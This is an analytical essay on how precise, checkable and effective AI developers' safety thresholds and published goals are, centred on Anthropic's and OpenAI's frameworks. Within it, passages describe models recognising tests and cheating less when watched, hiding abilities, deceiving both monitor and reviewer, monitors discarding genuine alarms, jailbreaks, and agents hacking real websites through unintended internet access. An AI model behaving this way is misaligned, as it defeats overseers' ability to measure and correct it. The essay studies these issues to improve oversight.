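Anthropic left the response open on purpose. It says it can't yet specify in great detail which safeguards will be needed, and that it found lists of required controls "overly rigid". It had already moved in this direction in October 2024, when it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also dropped a rule requiring a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the threshold, because nobody could reliably predict how large the buffer should be. This is the argument for leaving a goal vague when nobody knows what works. Anthropic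 was probably right that the figure of six had little basis, but a "sufficient" buffer has no more basis and is harder to criticise.

OpenAI's response to Critical hacking ability was even less definite until one of its models came close to that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 version, notes that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was still developing, was Critical. The company tightened access to the model, isolated its test environments, and used other systems to monitor everything the model did as an agent. It also paused the activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

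The 2025 wording didn't say who had to be satisfied with the safeguards or how, so readers could disagree about whether OpenAI did what it had promised. Some would say it did, because it specified the safeguards and stopped the work that lacked them. Others would say it should have stopped all development until somebody had shown that the new safeguards were good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI's measures may well have been adequate, but nobody could compare them with a standard OpenAI had set before it had a model to protect.

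Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an exception, because the response is easier to check than the trigger. An auditor can find out whether Anthropic keeps logs of its critical AI development work, but would find it much harder to work out how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI.

### Dates and names

Most of the deadlines are events such as deployment, but deployment to customers can be too late, because a model that hacks well or speeds up research can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model with High ability to improve AI triggered only security controls, which protect the model from theft but don't make its own work safer.

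Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap shows that a developer can set a calendar date when it has a definite task. One of its goals was to build, by 1 January 2027, a way of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties run from April to September 2026 and declared the goal complete in October.

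Better jailbreak testing is also one of the measures Anthropic plans for the automated research threshold. Anthropic had therefore finished much of one planned measure before announcing that it had reached the threshold, although the roadmap goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The goal's date got people working before anyone had settled whether the danger had arrived, which the threshold could not do.

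Anthropic is also unusually clear about who decides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and judge whether the assessment is adequate. The officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, oversees how the company carries it out, and can propose changes to it. Staff know whom to ask, but the officer who interprets an ambiguous threshold isn't independent, because he or she works for the company that has to comply with it.

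### What "acceptable" could mean

Older industries use the same vague words as AI developers, but often attach numbers to them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a University of Oxford report, gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, or about 3 in a million per year for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

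The British rule is a useful model because its two figures are a hundredfold apart. Between them, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which still calls for judgement. A regulator can therefore stop the worst cases without claiming to know exactly where acceptable risk begins.

SB 53 defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but not how likely that harm must be for the risk to be "material", which could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The Code of Practice requires developers to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so two developers could accept very different risks and both comply.

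Even "catastrophic" means different things in different texts. Anthropic's policy uses the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company deals with SB 53's definition in a separate document. An accident that killed 200 people could be a catastrophe under SB 53 but not under the policy. The two texts have different purposes, so the definitions needn't conflict, but an employee who hears that a model poses "no catastrophic risk" needs to know which definition the speaker is using.

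"Significantly more likely" raises a different problem, because its meaning depends on what the model is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use several baselines, including human performance and their own earlier models or those of rivals. They warn that a moving baseline can hide a growing danger. Suppose nobody considers a 10 per cent increase in risk significant, so each new model may be up to 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already on the market. The tenth new model could then be about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) times as risky as the original. A fixed baseline would reveal this increase, even if "significantly" remained vague.

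### One set of facts, two decisions

A hypothetical developer shows how much a few words in Anthropic's automated research threshold can matter. The developer measures its models on an index of general ability. Its best models gained 10 points two years ago, 14 last year and 27 this year. Each period covers at least three generations of models, as the policy requires for the baseline. The developer thinks it would have gained 13 points this year without AI's help, and it forecasts a gain of 29 next year, give or take 5. Everyone accepts these figures.

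Under the policy, the rate of progress must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. This year's progress of 27 is just over double the expected rate of 13. The second comparison depends on which earlier year was the fastest without significant help.

The first reader picks last year because engineers had begun to use AI to write code but still did most of the research, so she doesn't consider the help significant. Double last year's gain is 28, and the company reached only 27. The forecast of 29 could easily be wrong by more than a point, so she doesn't think the company can be said to "expect" a doubling. She decides the company has not reached the threshold.

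The second reader decides that the company has reached the threshold. He says that AI wrote half of last year's code, which is surely significant, so the last year without a significant AI contribution was the one before. Double that year's gain is only 20, and the company has already passed that. Even if the first reader were right about the baseline, the second would point out that the company's best estimate for next year is 29, and that expecting something just means thinking it more likely than not.

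Neither has made a mistake, because the policy doesn't specify how much help is "significant", how confident an expectation must be, or how far into the future it may extend.

A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable" in the policy. If a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information, Anthropic must have an outsider review the full version. If a company with the same policy has a clear lead, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. So the second reader might have to delay development that the first could continue.

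The word "model" is also ambiguous. A company can reach the threshold because its overall progress has doubled, even if no single model is responsible. The policy doesn't specify which of the company's models then count as highly capable. It could be all of them, the newest, or none, and the duties to delay and to arrange a review depend on the answer.

### What happened at Anthropic

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). It was less certain in the private version. Its best estimate there was also slightly under two, and it thought the true figure was probably lower still, but it accepted that the factor could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

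METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not take part in the assessment, compared METR's public findings with the policy's wording in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

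Anthropic's own documents then seemed to conflict. On 9 November, it said in a description of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. A day later, it told investors that the company had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's progress. But they don't establish whether Anthropic now has a highly capable model. The policy also covers a company that "will imminently develop" one. That provision could settle the matter, but Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind or when it expects them.

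Some of the disagreement was about evidence, much of which Anthropic kept confidential, and better wording would not have resolved that part. But a researcher who knew the factor was exactly 1.97 would still have had to decide whether that was close enough and how to treat next year's forecast.

Anthropic has repeatedly tried to improve this wording. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and some readers thought this meant that researchers had become twice as productive. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant twice as much progress in AI's abilities.

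The two readings differ greatly. In Anthropic's example of a ninefold yearly gain, computing power and algorithms each contribute a factor of 3. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3) for the total to reach 81, which means three years' progress in one. Cotra assumes that new algorithms depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Under that assumption, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with the same computing power takes nine times (3²) as much labour.

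If AI doubled the researchers' productivity, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), and overall progress would be only about 21 per cent faster. The company would then have reached the threshold if it refers to researcher productivity, but would be far from it if it refers to overall progress. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, so the company would have passed the weaker, productivity version long ago.

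In July, Anthropic changed the wording again so that the threshold would not apply if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic admits in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These revisions are a point in favour of precision, because people found the ambiguities by trying to apply the wording. A vaguer promise, such as to take great care when research speeds up, would not have prompted them to clarify it.

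### Acting when nobody is sure

OpenAI handled its own doubtful case better in one respect, because it strengthened its safeguards as soon as it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold for Critical hacking. Experts could dispute several words in that threshold, such as "many" and "hardened", but OpenAI did not wait for them to agree. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was Critical.

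A rule for doubtful cases can therefore make up for some vagueness in a threshold. How much doubt should be enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that acting unnecessarily costs *c*, that failing to act when the danger is real costs *h*, and that *p* is the probability that the model has reached the threshold. Acting is the better choice on average if

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

If missing a real crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability of a crossing passes 10 per cent. "Cannot rule out" is a less precise version of this rule. Taken literally, it is too strict, because a company can hardly ever rule out a crossing completely. But it works well when the safeguard is not too burdensome, as with Anthropic's Level 3 safeguards in 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports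 that the new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, which is substantial but a far smaller sacrifice than abandoning the model.

She also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra neared the threshold. This could improve the rules, since the company was learning what a Critical model needs. It also means the people writing the new response knew which product it would affect.

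In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that a threshold's exact wording matters less than it seems to. He expects developers to change the threshold or otherwise find a way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to respond if a model is obviously dangerous in the way the rule was meant to catch, even if it technically falls short. If he is right, employees can act sensibly on an imperfect threshold because they know what it is for. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is following the purpose of its rule or just avoiding the burden of complying. For that reason, Mowshowitz would like companies to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count.

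### What outside graders look for

Published grades of these policies have been low. In 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35 per cent for its risk management, OpenAI 33, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. xAI scored lowest of the four even though it used the most exact numbers in the table, but SaferAI graded it shortly before the version quoted above appeared. SaferAI also assessed how well each company identifies, measures and controls its risks, and a company can do all of these badly while stating one threshold very clearly. Both the grades and the table show that the policies leave a great deal out.

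In 2026, METR reviewed how Anthropic applied its policy. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed that the risk was low but doubted Anthropic's account of the threshold. A clear answer about either the threshold or the danger would therefore not have given a clear answer about the other.

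Ziosi and colleagues regard this gap as a basic weakness of capability thresholds, which use ability as a stand-in for risk. One open problem they list is how to define acceptable risk in a way meaningfully tied to harms. An exact number on a test would not solve this problem. xAI's limit on lying is exact, but nobody has shown how many people would be harmed if a model lied 49 per cent of the time instead of 51.

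They also ask how developers should stage and revise their objectives when goals conflict and the facts keep changing. Under existing standards, organisations should both set objectives early and keep refining them. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can do both if it decides in advance how it will act under the old wording while it writes the new. Otherwise, it may still be revising a threshold when it needs to know whether it has crossed that threshold.

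OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* makes being "measurable" one of five conditions for tracking a danger closely. This keeps goals evaluable, because a company can't tell when to act on an ability it can't measure. But being hard to measure doesn't make a danger smaller. An ability to deceive testers, for example, may be hard to measure for the same reason it is dangerous. Dangers like this need a different kind of goal, such as a deadline for finding a way to measure them.

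### Words that would settle the dispute

More exact wording could settle the two readers' disagreement without new research. The figures below are only suggestions, and another company would need its own.

| Current wording | What the readers dispute | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "observe or expect" | How sure must the company be, and how far ahead may it look? | Observe, or think at least 25 per cent likely within the next 12 months |
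| the fastest rate without "significant AI contributions" | Which year is the baseline? | A stated figure, such as 14 points a year on a named index |
| "substantially attributable" to automation | Would a fifth of the increase be enough? | At least half of the increase |
| "highly capable" model | Which models count once progress has doubled? | Every model that the company uses for AI research from that date |
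| keep logs of critical AI development | When must the work be finished? | Within 60 days, after which AI agents may not do unsupervised research until it is |

With these changes, the two readers would agree that the company has reached the threshold, and both would know what it must do and by when. The baseline is 14, so the company needs a gain of 28. This year's gain of 27 falls short, but the forecast is 29, give or take 5. That makes a gain of at least 28 more likely than not, and the rule requires only a 25 per cent chance. If the company gained 13 points without AI's help, AI also accounts for all of the increase over the baseline.

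The formula above gives 25 per cent if missing a crossing is three times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad should choose about 1 per cent. They would then be disagreeing about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which the company's board or a regulator can decide before anyone knows which model the decision will affect.

Like any other measure, the index would need an outside body to revise it. A company might also lower its forecasts to stay below 25 per cent. But the company would have to record a number, and outsiders who learned the number could later compare it with what happened.

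An exact response is harder to write, because nobody can yet list the safeguards that would make a fully automated research laboratory safe. But a company can leave the safeguards unspecified and still say who must be convinced that they work, and what it may not do until then. A promise not to deploy a model until its maker has "sufficiently" reduced the risk becomes much more definite if someone other than the maker decides what is sufficient.

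## Can anyone tell when a threshold has been crossed?

The two readers who disagreed about Anthropic's research threshold accepted the same figures, which is an advantage real companies don't have. Better wording settles a dispute only if people can find out the facts it refers to. A threshold such as "could take the place of a world-leading specialist" may be precise enough to debate, but it is not evaluable, because no instrument measures it.

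### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it expected its tests to show whether a model had reached a threshold. By 2026, it had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and it gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can't point to failed tests as evidence that they know too little to help anyone make a weapon. But it can't make a strong argument that they are dangerous either, because a model may answer questions about laboratory work very well and still be unable to get a novice through months of it.

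Anthropic was in this position in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In one of its tests, volunteers drafted plans for obtaining a biological weapon, and those who could use the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet, though a written plan is still far from an actual weapon. Anthropic had not determined that the model had passed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it switched on its Level 3 safeguards as a precaution.

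To get better evidence, Anthropic supported what it calls an "extensive wet-lab trial". In a wet lab, people handle real chemicals and biological samples, so a trial there can measure practical success instead of knowledge. In its account of the trial, Anthropic says only that the results "remain ambiguous" and does not give the design, the number of participants or any success rates.

An invented trial shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that 50 novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with a model's help and 50 attempt it without. Eight (16 per cent) succeed with the model and five (10 per cent) succeed without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +19 percentage points, so the model might reduce a novice's chance of success or nearly triple it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of six points, the organisers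 would need about 490 people in each group.

Anthropic also says that such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they end. This makes a reassuring result much less useful than an alarming one. If the old model helped novices a great deal, a stronger successor probably would too, but the successor might help even if the old model didn't.

A company can also use its assessment of a stronger model to judge a weaker one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, which Anthropic had already assessed. This saves a lot of testing, but any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the weaker one. A model that is weaker overall might also be better at one dangerous task.

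Doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold was enough to justify Anthropic's own safeguards, but not to persuade governments and rivals to act as well. A government asked to impose costs on a whole industry will reasonably want more evidence than one company's inability to rule out that its model has crossed a threshold.

### Sixteen members of staff

Companies have had even more trouble judging whether AI can automate AI research, partly because the tests keep becoming too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later. Anthropic adds that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, because the evidence for that is inside the companies.

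In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far from being able to fully automate" research in important fields. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were no longer informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR examined the survey when it reviewed the report.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 per cent, Anthropic would have recorded unanimous agreement that replacement was unlikely.

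Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR found no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five. But nobody asked the other eleven whether they had misunderstood the question, so the follow-up could only make the results more reassuring.

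METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 trial with experienced programmers, the participants thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. Better wording can correct some of the other errors, but not this kind. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral questions and an answer option for chances below 1 per cent.

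METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mostly because of evidence from outside the survey. The public had been using the model for months, and there were no credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. This evidence is better than an opinion poll, but companies can get it only after they release a model, so there is none for models they keep internal.

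### How fast is twice as fast?

By August, Anthropic was using another internal test, CoBench, in which models try to diagnose problems that its researchers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for the later Mythos 5. But Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about a month of ordinary progress.

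So Model 2 was a large or a small advance, depending on the test. The CoBench scores are also hard to compare, because Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which lowers that model's score. The 85 per cent mark is an estimate, since nobody has yet tested a model that could replace the staff. Anthropic still concluded that the pace of progress had not doubled, but as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports, it was "less confident" than before because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

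In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

This figure doesn't show how much faster the research went. If people did the other 74 per cent at their old pace, the total would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times what they would have done alone. On the same assumption, Claude would have to lead half the work to double the total. The real increase could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, because the work Claude leads may be less valuable than the rest. The change since February may be more informative than the figure itself, because a bias in the ratings matters less if it stays constant.

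Other evidence suggests a larger effect. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several economic models, all of which implied that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Even if the conclusion is right, doubling researchers' output would speed up progress by much less than a factor of two.

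*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR later got a much closer look, using about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI. But Anthropic's threshold is about progress in overall ability, measured against a period without significant help from AI. Engineers were already using AI a year earlier, and research includes many tasks that nobody can specify well.

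Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers to speed up. Publishing it might not have settled the question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Secrecy therefore explains why the public can't tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but even the people with access to the evidence can't tell.

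### What a test result is worth

Tests of dangerous abilities can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. Gekker and colleagues describe a test in which a model has to find a security flaw in code. If the code was in its training data, the model may remember the answer and seem more skilled than it is. If testers choose a flaw that wasn't in the training data, the model may look up the answer online. They can cut off its internet access, but real attackers have the internet, so the model may then seem less dangerous than it is.

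Suppose that 20 per cent of new models have a certain dangerous ability, and that a test flags 90 per cent of those that have it and clears 80 per cent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and the test flags 180 of them. It also flags 160 of the 800 safe ones. Only 180 of the 340 flagged models, or about 53 per cent, are dangerous. The test clears 660 models, of which 20, or about 3 per cent, are dangerous.

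The same test means something different as models improve and more of them have the ability.

| Share of models with the ability | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 3% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% |

Whether 3 per cent is low enough depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off for acting is 10 per cent, and a company facing the 20 per cent share would apply the safeguard to flagged models but not to cleared ones. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the cut-off is about 1 per cent, and even the cleared models need the safeguard. The test then can't affect the decision, so the company might as well skip it. To bring the cleared models below 1 per cent, the test would have to catch about 97 per cent of dangerous models instead of 90 per cent.

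Anthropic faces a similar problem when it monitors its own AI agents. Misconduct is rare, so most alarms are false. Mowshowitz reports that a second stage of filtering reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discards most of the genuine ones. People then review around 50 records a week. They couldn't keep up without the filter, but because it can discard genuine alarms, a week in which they find no misconduct is weaker evidence that none occurred than it seems.

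### Harms too rare to test for

Some thresholds depend on how often a model does something harmful, not whether it can. Testers can run the model many times and count the failures, but if they see none, they can conclude only that the failure rate is probably low, not that it is zero.

If a model fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, testers can ask which *p* would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

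(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so they would then need about 47,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a model given a million tasks a day would still fail about 100 times a day.

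The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the testers write 300 situations and run each one 100 times. If the model always behaves the same way in the same situation, they have 30,000 results but only 300 independent trials, and cannot support an upper bound below 1 per cent.

Engineers in other fields deal with rare accidents by testing the parts of a system separately. Suppose that a disaster requires a model to attempt something harmful, a monitor to miss it, and a person to approve the result. If each happens at most 1 time in 100, independently of the others, a disaster happens at most 1 time in a million. Testers could support each of the three figures with 300 trials without a failure, while testing the whole system directly would take 3 million.

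This method works well for pumps and valves, which can't time their failures to coincide. It is less reliable for AI, since a model might misbehave mainly when the monitor is unlikely to notice, or write a misleading explanation that deceives both the monitor and the person. The three failures would then tend to happen together, and the real risk could be much closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in a million.

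### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual or do worse at a task than they could.

Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores, by cheating if necessary, and then gave it programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. The model cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the task as a test of cheating, and it often wrote in its reasoning that honesty was the desired behaviour in such a test. Presenting the task this way made little difference to a version without the special training. The researchers created this tendency deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is in ordinary models, but it does show that a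 test can measure how a model responds to being tested.

Recognition also makes large numbers of trials less informative. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Out of 30,000 clean trials, only 3,000 provide information about its behaviour in real use, so they support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no information about real use, however many are run.

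In February, Anthropic did not believe that Opus 4.6 was good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's later models probably lack strong hidden abilities too, but points out that much of the evidence comes from tests, where a model with hidden abilities would conceal them. Anthropic can also examine records of a model's ordinary work and study its internal processes, so the reasoning isn't entirely circular. But as models get better at recognising tests, a good test result needs more support from these other sources.

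### Aiming for what nobody can recognise

If nobody can tell whether a goal has been reached, the goal may seem pointless. Philosophers have debated this about truth as a goal. Charles Peirce claimed in 1877 that people who investigate a question want only a settled belief, not a true one. He reasoned that anyone who firmly believes something also thinks it is true, so she can't tell a true belief of her own from a false one. Richard Rorty argued similarly that people should aim for justified beliefs rather than true ones, because someone who doubts a belief can look for reasons for and against it but has no separate way to check whether it is true.

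Olsson treats these as claims about rational goal-setting. He calls two goals "end-state evaluation equivalent" for a person if, on reaching one, she can't tell which one she has reached. Peirce's argument depends on the principle that when two goals are equivalent in this way, the logically weaker one is more rational. Rorty's argument depends on a similar principle, which favours the goal that gives clearer directions.

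Olsson rejects both principles and answers Peirce's with an example. A meter shows whether the air contains too much of a dangerous pollutant, but it sometimes goes wrong, and there is no other way to check. Someone could aim just to use the meter, or she could set the stronger goal of using it and correctly determining whether the air is safe. After taking a reading, she can't tell whether she has reached the stronger goal or only the weaker one. By Peirce's principle, she should aim only to use the meter. Olsson disagrees, because finding out whether the air is safe is a much more inspiring goal and may lead her to try harder.

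The example relies on an intuition about what inspires people, but Olsson also gives an argument that doesn't. Someone who wants only a settled belief can get one by ignoring awkward evidence, whereas someone who wants the truth has a reason to collect evidence and test her ideas. A person should therefore pursue the two goals differently, even if she couldn't tell at the end whether she had reached the truth or only a settled belief.

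An AI company might adopt the goal "never release a dangerous model without safeguards" or the goal "never release a model that fails our danger test without safeguards". Both may lead to the same decision on the day of a release. But a company that adopts only the second can meet it by training the model to pass, and has no reason to improve a test that misses things, whereas a company that adopts the first has to care how often the test is wrong. A goal can therefore guide action even if nobody can tell when it has been met, as long as people can distinguish better evidence of it from worse.

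But this defence of end-states doesn't work for triggers. A scientist can pursue the truth for decades without knowing whether she has found it. People use a trigger to decide when to act, so they must be able to recognise when it has been reached. Scientists can also correct one another's mistakes later, often with little harm done, whereas a company that wrongly decides a model is below its threshold for biological weapons may not discover the mistake until there is an attack.

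Olsson recommends combining the two goals about belief, with truth as the inspiring aim and justification as the sub-goal that guides people's work. An AI company could likewise keep the aim of never releasing an unprotected dangerous model, and require its safeguards whenever it can't argue convincingly that a model is safe without them. Outside reviewers can judge whether the company has a convincing argument, as METR did with the staff survey.

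### Tests, margins and visible events

Better tests would help most where the main problem is too little evidence. Larger laboratory trials could reduce uncertainty about biology, and testers could make their tests harder to recognise by basing them on records of real work. Neither would help much with rare harms, which require more trials than anyone can run, or with automated research, where people have a lot of data but disagree about what it means.

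A wider safety margin helps with slow tests. If an ability doubles every *t* months and it takes *d* months to test for it and build the safeguard, the company should start when its models are below the dangerous level by a factor of

2^(*d*/*t*).

With a doubling time of six months and a delay of a year, it should start at a quarter of the dangerous level, or at an eighth if the doubling time falls to four months. As with Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer, the margin is hard to quantify, because nobody has a scale on which a model can have a quarter of the ability to help a novice make a weapon. A company could set a time limit instead. For example, the safeguard could become due if the company can't show within three months that a new model lacks the ability.

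The other option is to define the threshold by an observable event instead of an ability. One such event is a new low in pretraining loss, which Kaplan considers useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Events that the company controls are more promising. A company may not know whether its AI agents could replace its researchers, but it should know whether it has allowed them to start a large training run, or change the code that monitors them, without a person's approval. The goal could require a safeguard to be in place before the company gives that permission.

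This would work especially well for automated research, where much of the danger comes from people handing over work they no longer check. It would work poorly for biological weapons, because the dangerous event would happen in a stranger's laboratory. The best available rule there is probably still the precautionary one that Anthropic followed in May 2025.

A company can fail to notice even an event in its own systems. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 test runs, and that in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. So to enforce a rule about what AI agents may do without permission, someone must regularly check what they can already do.

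## Do published goals change what companies do?

A company can publish a precise goal, measure its progress and still do what it would have done anyway. To judge whether a safety goal is achievement-inducing, we have to compare what the company did with what it would have done without the goal. Nobody can observe the latter, so the judgment depends largely on what else could explain the result.

### A deadline and a fifth of the computing power

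In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI set out to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The company admitted that it might fail, and said it would count the problem as solved only if other researchers found the evidence convincing. It formed a team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, and promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the work.

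The team lasted less than eleven months. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other work. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people who knew the team's work. Speaking anonymously, they all said that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

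One of them said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the share. Without that explanation, the promise could be very hard to break even though it contained a number. It could have meant 20 per cent of computing power in each of the four years, or 5 per cent in each, which is a quarter as much. It could also have meant 1 per cent in each of the first three years and 17 per cent in the last, in which case a team with almost no computing power after a year would have been on schedule.

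OpenAI could also have kept this promise without anyone's help, and keeping it became easier with time because it covered only the company's computing power as of July 2023. If the company's total tripled every year, the full 20 per cent would have shrunk to less than 1 per cent of the total by July 2026. The shortfall is therefore more revealing than missing the July 2027 deadline would be, because a missed deadline would mainly show that alignment is difficult.

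Leike blamed the company's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn's sources also cited office politics. Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. As a result, the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Five sources said the shortage then got worse, though another said it had existed from the start. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended a different approach to safety, with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones.

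On any of these accounts, the published goal did little to protect the team after its allies lost influence, which is when a team most needs such a goal. The goal may have had some effect earlier. The announcement also advertised jobs, and in December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But several members came from OpenAI's previous alignment team and might have done similar work without the goal.

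### Safeguards that a launch depended on

Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons are the best evidence that a published goal can work. The company's 2023 policy required stricter protection for models that could help people make such weapons. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for this protection. The company planned to control who could use the models with fewer restrictions, block dangerous requests and answers in real time, check conversations again afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. Seven months later, it switched on its Level 3 safeguards as a precaution.

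Anthropic says the policy led it to treat these safeguards as requirements for launching a model. The order of events supports this, since the company published the rule, then the plan, and had the safeguards working before it was sure any model needed them. But Anthropic was assessing its own policy while asking people to accept a replacement that dropped the promise to pause. It also had other reasons to build the safeguards, such as fear of lawsuits and scandal. Some other companies have since built similar classifiers. They may have been following Anthropic's example, or they may have built them anyway as a precaution.

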